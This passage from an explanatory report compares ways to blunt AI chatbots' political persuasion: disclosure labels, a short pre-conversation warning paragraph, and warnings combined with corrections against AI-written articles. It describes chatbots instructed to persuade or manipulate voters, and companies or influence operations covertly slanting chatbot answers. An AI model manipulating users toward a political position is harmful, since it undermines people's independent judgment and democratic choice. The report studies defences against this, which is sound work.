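| A prominent label saying the content was AI-generated | 13.1 points |
| The label, plus the chatbot's aim and its actual instructions | 6.3 points |

The label failed because 98–99% of people knew without it that they had been talking to an AI. Revealing the chatbot's aim cut its effect by about half and also made people think worse of the campaign behind it. Campaigners therefore have a reason to hide their aims unless the law requires disclosure. The EU already requires political advertisements to identify their sponsors, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest applying the same principle to chatbots.

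The trial used one model and chose issues on which earlier participants had been fairly easy to persuade, so its exact figures may not apply to other models or issues. Disclosure also depends on the persuader's honesty, and neither a foreign influence operation nor a company secretly slanting its chatbot's answers will disclose what it is doing.

A general warning avoids this problem, because anyone can give it. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, showed some participants a short paragraph before they talked to a chatbot about politics. It explained that language models can sound confident while presenting information selectively, and that someone can instruct them to persuade or manipulate. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced the change in people's views by 48% (95% confidence interval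 37–60%) and had no significant effect on their trust in AI generally. In the second experiment, also telling people which side the chatbot would take added no detectable protection.

The reduction is smaller than it sounds, about 2 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Participants also read the warning just before the conversation, whereas the effect of a school lesson might wear off before a voter meets a persuasive chatbot.

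If a warning halves the effect of both sides' chatbots, it also halves the advantage of the side with more reach. In the three-to-one illustration, side A's lead would fall from 1.0 point to 0.5. But a warning would also weaken chatbots that offer accurate corrections. Orchinik and Rand did not test the warning on conspiracy theories, where AI persuasion has done some good.

Warnings seem to work less well against written articles. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* tested warnings and corrections in two experiments with 1,223 participants. An advance warning about AI sources lowered people's trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the influence of a misleading article. A correction afterwards did reduce it, and the warning and correction together removed it entirely. Because a correction can only answer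 a known claim, this combination suits published articles and swarm posts better than private conversations.
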